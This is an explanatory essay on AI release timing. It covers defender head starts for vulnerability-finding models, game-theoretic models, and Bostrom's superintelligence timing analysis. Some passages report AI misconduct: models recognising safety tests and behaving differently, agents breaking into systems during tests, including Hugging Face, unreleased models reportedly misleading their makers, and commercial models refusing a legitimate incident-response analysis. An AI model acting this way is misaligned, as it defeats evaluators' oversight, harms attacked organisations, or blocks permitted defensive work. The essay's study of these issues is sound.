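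A test is also less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked them to tell which was which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. By 2026, developers were dealing with models that suspected they were being tested in their own safety tests, as Astra and Mythos 5.2 showed.

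Suppose a model recognises a share *k* of its tests and always behaves well in those. If testers see it misbehave in a share *m* of all tests, its true rate of misbehaviour on tasks it does not recognise as tests is *m* / (1 − *k*). A measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2% if the model recognises half the tests, but 10% if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is zero whatever the true rate is.

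This is a strong argument for watching a model do real work before general release. The model has less reason to suspect a test when its tasks are real, and staff can limit its access while they watch. But the method is risky, as the break-ins during tests in 2026 showed. It may also miss behaviour that appears only when a model believes nobody is monitoring it.

### Limited release, longer testing and open weights

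The cases support different choices for different failures.

| Failure | Where developers can best find it | Can they repair the harm? | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and other faults of personality | Small trials that ask open questions | Usually, if they act quickly | Early limited release |
| Rare harm to vulnerable users | Wide use, if someone reviews the warning signs | Often not | Access that widens slowly |
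| Sexualised images of real people | A simple test | No | Testing first |
| New methods of criminal misuse | Live accounts | Only partly | Hosted release with monitoring |
| Help with biological weapons | Controlled laboratory trials | No | Longer testing |
| Misbehaviour that a model hides during tests | Real work under close supervision | Depends on what the model can reach | Limited use before general release |

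Only two of these failures, rare harms and new criminal methods, give a developer much reason to want a large public audience. Even for these, the developer can start with a smaller audience. The cases therefore support early use more than early general release.

All of this assumes the developer hosts the model. If OpenAI had published the weights of the sycophantic GPT-4o, it could not have withdrawn the model and would have had no records of what the model was doing to users. Open weights let far more outsiders study a model, and they may find faults the developer missed, but the developer can fix those faults only in later versions.

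Hosting a model before publishing its weights would reveal many personality faults, but it wouldn't show what happens once people remove the safeguards, because they need the weights to do that. The developer has to test for that itself. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and judged that even this version fell short of the High level in its safety framework. In July, it had postponed the release to allow more time for safety tests.

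## Whether a head start protects defenders

Some people want to give defenders a strong model first, in the hope that defenders will find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same model. This works only if the repairs are installed on the computers that attackers target. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, by contrast, helped the company learn what a criminal could do with the weights but didn't repair any software a criminal might attack.

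### The race over a single flaw

An attacker has to find a flaw, then write and run an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw). A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Users then have to install it. A hospital that tests every update before installing it on systems that hold patient records may take weeks, and attackers can break in until it has finished.

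Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. People who never update may therefore be in more danger after the patch is published than before.

Researchers who find flaws in other people's software have long faced a similar timing problem. If they publish at once, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists, but if they never publish, the software's maker has little reason to hurry. The usual compromise is to give the maker a deadline before publishing, as Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues describe in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026). The best deadline, a problem Arora, Telang and Xu analysed formally in 2008, is long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to make it start. The industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), if a patch comes sooner,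 researchers usually wait about 45 days after it before publishing so that users have time to update.

A fixed delay protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves in the meantime and most users update before attackers can turn the patch into an exploit. AI makes both less likely. Landolt and colleagues report that turning a patch into an exploit used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. An AI company can try to make up some of the lost time by giving defenders its model early.

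### How Anthropic gave defenders Mythos first

Anthropic (2026) says its staff got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and that the company began using it that month to search open-source software for flaws.

It also let Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, try the early version. Mozilla had already fixed 22 security flaws found with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to an announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). It found 271 more with Mythos and fixed them in Firefox 150, released in the week of 21 April.

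Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Attackers usually have to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so even a high-severity flaw may not be enough to take over the browser by itself. Mozilla doesn't generally build exploits to check which flaws would work. The 271 fixes made Firefox safer, but nobody knows how many attacks they prevented.

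Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and few open-source projects have that many people to call on.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic began the limited release, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. By 22 May the project had about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain essential software, and they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic said then that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. It later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

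Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it. If the safeguards worked, the partners kept their head start after the launch, because the public could not use the model's most dangerous abilities. The jailbreak reported that month made this less certain.

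In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for vetted security workers and created three levels of access. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the lowest level covers defensive work such as studying malware. The next adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and the highest is for testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks.

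### How many repairs reached users

Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws its models find in open-source software.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

The last row doesn't show how many users are safer. Anthropic (2026) warns that few people may have installed a patch that maintainers have released, and neither Anthropic nor Mozilla appears to have published installation figures. The share probably varies widely between products. Firefox updates itself by default, so most of its users probably got the 271 fixes within weeks. Mythos also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but each device maker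 has to add the new version to its products before customers are safe.

In May, Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches. The 90-day deadline had not passed for most flaws, Anthropic could miss patches that maintainers released without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to report flaws more slowly. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

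The November figures show that the deadline explains only part of the problem. By November, all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May were more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for these flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch. The true share may be lower, because some reports were false alarms, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates and stopped counting them.

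Using a stricter count, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Neither company has explained the difference between 217 and 629. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has also disputed the quality of the reports. He examined 34 of the 45 he received and concluded that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

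Glasswing's partners found far more flaws than Anthropic did. They verified at least 129,000 from April to July, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that these figures came from only 33 organisations. It also reports that more than 9,300 patches have been released so far, including those for flaws that Anthropic found. That is about 7 patches for every 100 flaws, although one patch can repair several.

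Organisations can fix flaws faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a tool for scanning company software, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general release. This suggests that many defenders need more people to check and repair flaws, not earlier access to the strongest model.

VulnCheck attributes the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. The head start may have protected defenders, but attackers may also have had easier targets or exploited some of the flaws without anyone noticing.

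### A game between a company, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues study the order of access with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. An AI company moves first, choosing how many weeks the defender will have a new model before the attacker gets it. The company can choose zero weeks, which is immediate public release, or withhold the model from both sides for the full 48 weeks of the game.

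The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, with a chance of success that depends on the model it has. After the defender publishes a patch, about a ninth of users install it each week. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. The attacker gains as much as the defender loses, and the damage falls as more users install the patch.

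To solve the game, the researchers find each side's best move in the last week and work backwards. The company's payoff is

*U* = *u* − *c* × *W*

where *u* is the defender's welfare, *W* is the number of weeks the attacker waits, and *c* is the cost of each week's delay. One unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. The researchers set *c* at 0.05.

No one has measured the weekly chances of success, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5.1, estimate them for five AI models using published test results. GPT-5.1 played five security specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Their average estimate of the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rose from 14% with Opus 4.6 to 26% with Mythos Preview, but the chance of writing a patch rose only from 24% to 31%.

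A step with a 26% chance of success each week takes an average of 3.8 weeks (1/0.26). Adding up the average times for the steps gives the average time each side needs for one flaw if the attacker finds it independently.

| Who has Mythos | Attacker has an exploit | Defender publishes a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both | After 7.1 weeks | After 10.2 weeks |
| Neither; both have Opus 4.6 | After 11.7 weeks | After 13.2 weeks |
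| Only the defender | After 11.7 weeks | After 10.2 weeks |

The defender usually finishes first only in the last case, so in this game, giving defenders the model first works better than releasing it to everyone immediately or withholding it from everyone. Immediate release speeds up the attacker more than the defender, and withholding the model leaves the defender with slower tools.

In the full game with two flaws, the company does best by giving the defender a head start of about 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, this raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The company loses 1.2 units from the delay, but its overall payoff rises by about 2.3.

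Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation 150 times for each of four successive model releases, varying the estimated rates. A head start was best in 80% to 95% of these runs, depending on the release. These runs included only one flaw, and the typical best window for Mythos was 12 weeks. With two flaws, the window doubled to 24 weeks, so the game can't show how long defenders would need for thousands.

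### What the game leaves out

The length of the window depends largely on the value chosen for *c*, the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on what delay costs a company, so they chose a value from the range that leads to neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay. In this game, a longer window never helps the attacker, so only the cost of delay limits its length.

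The rates are also more uncertain than the range of 80% to 95% suggests. One language model played all five roles, so they share its mistakes, and their disagreement doesn't measure how wrong they might all be.

Some of the game's assumptions make the defender look too strong. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and users update faster than the evidence suggests. The industry average for repairing a flaw is 63 days. The researchers had every user install the patch within that time, so the average user waits only about half as long. An attacker with Mythos also needs more than three weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit, although the researchers say elsewhere that this now takes hours. They found that the speed of this step had little effect on their results.

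Most importantly, the game leaves out other ways for attackers to get the capability, such as stealing the model, getting it from a careless partner or using a rival's. Its attackers keep using the old model until the company gives them access to the new one. The game also has a single defender, who gets access immediately. In reality, some defenders are partners with early access, and others get the model when everyone else does.

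### When withholding delays the wrong people

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) considers the possibility that attackers find a substitute for a withheld model. A state agency or well-funded criminal group may steal a model, copy it by distillation or use a foreign one, but a small hospital usually can't. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model gives the attackers a head start.

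In Commey's main example, attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for the model, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the model at that point would give the capability to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

Release can still do more harm than good. Opportunistic attackers, such as a teenager who wants to damage a school's network, have little ability to find substitutes for the model, so almost all of the capability it gives them is new. A capability may also help attackers more than defenders, and a developer can't recall published weights.

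Commey weighs these effects in a calculation with four policies and finds that each can be best.

| Assumptions | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Very little opportunistic misuse | Open weights with few restrictions |
| Moderate misuse, especially if sophisticated attackers find substitutes quickly | Open weights with safeguards, released immediately |
| Higher misuse | Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards |
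| Severe misuse, and sophisticated attackers find substitutes slowly | Continued controlled access |

With the main example's values, giving defenders the model first narrowly beats releasing it immediately with safeguards. The best head start is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. When he assumes that people need time to learn to use a downloaded model, immediate release does better only if defenders learn faster than sophisticated attackers.

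He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44% of them, defenders first in 31%, controlled access in 18% and lightly restricted weights in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32% of combinations, almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

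Fable 5 doesn't exactly match any of the four policies. Anthropic hosts it and can withdraw it, as under controlled access, but anyone can pay to use it. The results therefore apply more to open weights than to Anthropic's decision in June.

### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

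*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the defenders' deployment rate and *λ* is the attackers' substitution rate, both per year, and *τ* is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers found a substitute if the window never ended. The bracketed term is the chance that defenders finish or attackers find a substitute, or both, before the window ends.

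The table uses illustrative inputs, not measurements. It sets *μ* at 4, so defenders need three months on average. This is the fastest rate in Commey's standard range, and his main example uses 2.5.

| Attackers' rate | Three-month window | Six-month window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 0.95 (about 13 months on average) | 57% | 74% | 81% |
| *λ* = 3 (four months on average) | 47% | 55% | 57% |

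When attackers are fast, a longer window helps little. With *λ* at 3, extending the window from three months to six raises the defenders' chance by 8 percentage points. Working twice as fast within the original three months would raise it from 47% to 68%.

Anthropic's open-source figures imply that *μ* is much lower than 4. Even if all 629 patches were for the flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws had a known patch 164 days later. That gives a *μ* of about 1.1, before counting the time users take to install the patches. At that rate, a six-month window gives defenders a 34% chance if *λ* is 0.95 and a 23% chance if it is 3. The estimate is rough because of the duplicates and unannounced patches, and large organisations that repair their own software are much faster. It still suggests that selected access alone won't protect most open-source software in time.

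### How soon substitutes appeared

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to break into. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one from start to finish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the institute's network range within weeks. A second company therefore matched this ability quickly, but that doesn't mean criminals could do the same, because OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 and controls how people use it.

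Open-weight models better indicate when attackers will get a substitute, because users can remove their safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier overall. For cyber tasks, Commey cites the UK institute's July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025. Anthropic says GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos by October, about six months after Glasswing began, which is consistent with the July estimate.

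Open models can also be cheaper to use. The institute estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. It based these estimates on advertised prices and left out the attacker's labour. The attempts may not have been equally successful.

If four months is the right lag, *λ* = 3 is more accurate than 0.95. But these lags are the times between releases of models with similar scores, whereas *λ* depends on when attackers can use a substitute. Attackers could get the capability earlier by stealing it, or later if they lack enough computing power.

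The formula also assumes that attackers are equally likely to find a substitute in any week. Suppose instead that one appears after exactly four months. With *μ* at 4, a three-month window would then give defenders a 63% chance, and any window of four months or more would give them 74%. This favours three or four months of early access, but waiting longer would add no further head start.

### Who gets access first

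Early access protects only the systems that its recipients can repair. If partners maintain 40% of the software that attackers would target and each has a 74% chance of finishing repairs in time, the head start protects about 30% of that software on average. Adding partners increases this share but also makes a leak more likely.

Maintainers of widely used software are the obvious choice for first access, because one repair can protect many organisations. Operators such as banks and hospitals need the patches soon afterwards, and time to test and install them. Giving more security workers access can then bring in people who know systems the first partners missed. This sequence lets many defenders benefit from the repairs before they can use the model, but while access is limited, the public still knows little about what the model can do.

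Maintainers also need help with the reports. Many are volunteers, and a company that sends them hundreds of unchecked findings adds to their work before it protects them. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check some of its findings, but in October it said it still didn't have enough people to do this. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to verify flaws found with AI and pass them to the right defenders. The announcement included no figures on how much faster anyone was repairing them.

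Commey recommends tying the end of early access to concrete results, such as tested patches and protected systems. Partners may not repair much in a fixed number of days. But if the company waits for every partner to finish, attackers may find a substitute for the model first.

Safeguards that are too strict can keep defenders from benefiting from a model even after general release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face recommends that organisations keep a tested open model ready for such emergencies, though it doesn't want providers to remove their safeguards. Anthropic's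 lowest level of vetted access now covers this kind of work, but a company under attack would need to have applied in advance.

### Why biology may differ

A model that found a dangerous change to a virus wouldn't necessarily help anyone protect people from it. A software maker can send the same repair to millions of computers in a day, but developing a vaccine and getting it to people takes far longer. After scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, it took almost 11 months for a Western regulator to authorise the first vaccine, and manufacturing and distributing the doses took much longer.

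Commey's example of a nearly useless window could describe such a case, although he doesn't discuss biology. Defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4). A one-year window gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first, and an unlimited one is hardly better.

Biological attackers are also slower than hackers, because they have to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. This may give defenders more time than the example suggests. Some preparations, such as better ventilation and stores of protective masks, work against many diseases, so governments can begin them without early access to any model.

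Refusing dangerous biology requests barely hinders most defenders, so a company can keep refusing them from the public and give vetted researchers separate access. A head start of a few months before general release makes little sense for this kind of help, because defenders would probably be no better prepared when it ended.

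## How the best release date is calculated

Giving defenders a model first makes everyone else wait for it, so the head start has to prevent enough harm to outweigh the benefits lost during the wait. The same rule applies to any delay. A developer should hold a model back for another month if doing so lowers the expected harm from release by more than the value of the lost benefits. Expected harm is the chance of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the harm, added up over all the events that release makes more likely.

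Suppose releasing a model today would cause $50 million of expected harm, and work on its safeguards would lower this figure over the following months. Each month of delay costs users and the company a combined $8 million.

| Release after | Expected harm | Benefits lost by waiting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| 1 month | $30 million | $8 million | $38 million |
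| 2 months | $20 million | $16 million | $36 million |
| 3 months | $15 million | $24 million | $39 million |
| 4 months | $13 million | $32 million | $45 million |

The second month of waiting prevents $10 million of harm at a cost of $8 million, but the third prevents only $5 million at the same cost, so the best release date is after two months. A company that considered only its own finances would release at once if it paid for a tenth of the harm and lost $4 million in sales each month, because the first month of waiting would save it $2 million and cost it $4 million.

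Looking only one month ahead can also lead a developer to release too early. Suppose a new classifier takes three months to build, and the expected harm stays at $50 million until it is ready, then falls to $10 million. Waiting one month prevents no harm, but waiting all three lowers the total cost from $50 million to $34 million, made up of $10 million in expected harm and $24 million from the delay.

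To use the rule, a developer must estimate what people lose each month without the model, how much harm its release would add, and how quickly waiting lowers that harm. If a substitute is available, people lose less by waiting, but waiting also prevents less harm. Nobody has good figures for most of this, which is why Landolt and colleagues had to pick a value for the loss from delay in their game. The calculation is easier when the benefits and harms are of the same kind and someone already counts them.

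### Self-driving cars

Road deaths meet both conditions. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, published *The Enemy of Good*, a study of how safe self-driving cars should be before consumers can buy them. They modeled road deaths over the coming decades in 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures.

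| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average human driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting 20 years results in 520,000 more deaths, or about 26,000 for each year of delay. Kalra and Groves found that launching early usually saved more lives in the near term, and that waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of their scenarios.

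They stressed that self-driving cars improve with experience, so more miles on public roads make them safer sooner. In these two scenarios, however, an early launch makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner. Much of the gain arises because people replace their cars slowly, and an early launch lets them start 20 years earlier.

The result depends on the assumption that the first cars are already slightly safer than human drivers. Putting them on the road then prevents more deaths than it causes from the first day, so a delay has no net harm to reduce. Waiting might save lives if the first cars were worse than human drivers, or if one software fault could crash every car at once. Frontier models are closer to the case of the software fault, because a single attack using one of them could do more damage than months of ordinary use would prevent.

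Kalra herself didn't recommend launching at the first opportunity. She warned that a crash involving even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time and said he had no influence on the work.

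Neither scenario has happened. No one could buy such a car in 2020, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, instead opened driverless taxi services one city at a time. In 2025 its researchers reported that over about 57 million miles its cars had roughly 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. These are the company's own figures, and they cover too few miles to show much about deaths, because US drivers have only slightly more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. But they suggest that a developer can make its cars much safer through limited release, without first selling them to everyone. Kalra's warning also proved right. In 2023 a taxi run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up the taxi business a year later.

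### Launching superintelligence or never launching it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

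His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Let *L*₀ be the number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence and *L*₁ the number they can expect after a successful launch. If a launch has a chance *p* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, which means *p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the average time people alive today have left to live. He sets *L*₁ at 1,400 years, the average they would have left if their yearly chance of dying stayed at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. The limit on *p* is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

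Almost all of that 97% comes from the assumption that AI ends ageing. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. If life after launch were also better, so that each of those 60 years was worth twice as much as a year of life today, the limit would rise to 67%.

The model is of little use for choosing a release date because it leaves out the option of launching later. A patient who prefers surgery to no surgery may still do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon.

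### When another year of waiting pays

Suppose a successful launch would give people such long lives that the few years before it hardly matter. Someone alive today then mainly needs to survive both the wait and the launch. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens now, *p*′ the chance if it happens a year later, and *m* the chance of dying from something else during the year. Launching now gives a survival chance of 1 − *p*, and waiting gives (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p*′). Waiting is better if

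*p* − *p*′ > *m* × (1 − *p*′)

The chance of catastrophe usually changes little in a year, so *p* can replace *p*′ on the right-hand side. The rule is then to wait if a year's delay will lower the chance of catastrophe by more than the yearly death rate times the chance that people survive the launch. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

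The best release date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year should wait even if the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by just 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying would gain nothing by waiting, even if the delay removed the risk of catastrophe entirely. Bostrom accepts that the best date is generally earlier for the old, the sick and the poor than for the young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore mean launching sooner.

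In his own timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. The best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk today, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). The discount rate *ρ* reflects how much less people value a year of life for each year further away it lies. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The appendix of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the results for many combinations. These are some of them for a discount rate of 3%.

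| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the column for a 20% risk, the wait is shorter when safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly. Very slow research barely makes the launch safer while people die during the delay, and very fast research is soon done. The longest waits occur when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

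These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom's models assume too high a death rate. To match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year from the start, whereas his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% a year. The 40-year average is right, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now, so his models overstate the deaths during a short delay about threefold.

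With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.8% in the formula lengthens the best wait from 2.6 years to about 13 years. That figure is somewhat too high because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages, but the wait would still be several times as long as the one in the table.

Other changes to the model matter less. The best wait is longer if people dislike risking their lives, and shorter if life after launch is better as well as longer. Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait because the extra centuries of life are far off and so count for less, but it can shorten the wait if life after launch is so much better that impatient people want to reach it soon.

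### A pause once the system exists

In the timing model, safety research progresses at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks it would go fastest just after developers had built an AGI, because they could then study the real system. In a fuller model, he divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until a company could deploy an AGI. The second is a deliberate pause, during which progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slower as researchers run out of problems they know how to solve.

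For a wide range of starting risks, the best pause in this model lasts between a few months and a few years. When Bostrom also lets the length of the first phase vary, shortening it is often best, because safety work is more productive once the system exists. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

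The advice to hurry depends on that burst of progress, but having the system helps researchers only if they can learn the truth about it. If an AGI misled its makers, as some unreleased models reportedly did in 2026, they might learn little during the pause, and they would have given up years of slower work on systems they could still understand.

Bostrom defines the pause as the time between AGI becoming available and its being "rolled out at scale", so it delays general release but not internal use. During the pause, researchers run the system in restricted environments, gradually increase its capabilities and may use it to speed up their own safety work. The progress he expects depends partly on this use.

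The model also assumes that the system cannot cause a catastrophe before launch, although AI Futures Notes and others consider internal use dangerous in itself. The rule for waiting can include this danger. Suppose internal use during the pause carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Each year of waiting then exposes people to a risk of about 1.8% instead of 0.8%, so at a launch risk of 10%, a year's delay has to lower the launch risk by about 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.7. A pause would therefore be worth extending for longer if internal use were tightly limited.

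Bostrom also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Safety work lowers this risk, and after each 20% reduction the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best plan, the launch date depends on the test results. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In most cases, the developer launches within a year or two.

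These tests are crude. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass barely helps tell them apart. Repeated tests do identify the most dangerous systems. This supports the view that release should depend on conditions rather than dates, provided that whoever runs the tests is willing to act on a failure.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move the work into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He would rather a leading company use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which is shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his models.

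### Future generations, consent and the 97% bargain

The most common objection is that the calculation leaves out people not yet born, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. If they count, the harm of waiting is measured by the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, instead of by the yearly death rate. With a 0.1% chance of that and a 10% launch risk, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by just 0.09 percentage points. Under this version of the rule, humanity should keep waiting as long as safety research makes even slight progress.

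Bostrom helped to found the study of such long-term risks, so the paper surprised many of his readers. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the paper lets Bostrom argue for haste while denying that he recommends it. Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom should take responsibility for which analysis he publishes first, because policymakers may act on this one before he writes the other. Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately.

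The reply is reasonable for a philosophy paper whose title mentions "existing people", but people alive today care about more than how long and how well they live. Many also want their grandchildren to have a future, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live to see the benefits. That argument works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover a wish for humanity to survive, which would lengthen the wait even if only existing people's wishes counted.

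A second objection, from Haggstrom, is that the paper never mentions consent. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks a company should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before it launches a superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't appear to have answered this directly. He comes closest in a footnote, where he observes that what people say they want may differ from what is in their interest, for instance because they misjudge the risk.

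Waiting is less final than launching, even if the people who die during a delay haven't consented to it either. After a catastrophic launch, nobody can choose anything. If the world waits, it can still launch later if a majority wants to, although some people will have died in the meantime.

A third objection is that Bostrom's simplest model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. This is because, as Bostrom notes, the model's chance of catastrophe could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. Almost anyone would call killing 97% of people an atrocity. If future generations matter at all, a 97% chance that everyone dies is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children.

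Bostrom answers that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. He also thinks killing people selected by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers are the same.

This answers the objection to the 97% figure but not the objection to the method, because the timing model also favours launching while the risk of killing everyone is high. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the undiscounted formula gives a launch when it is still about 32%. With a death rate of 0.8% instead of 2.5%, the launch comes when the risk is about 12%, which is lower but still high.

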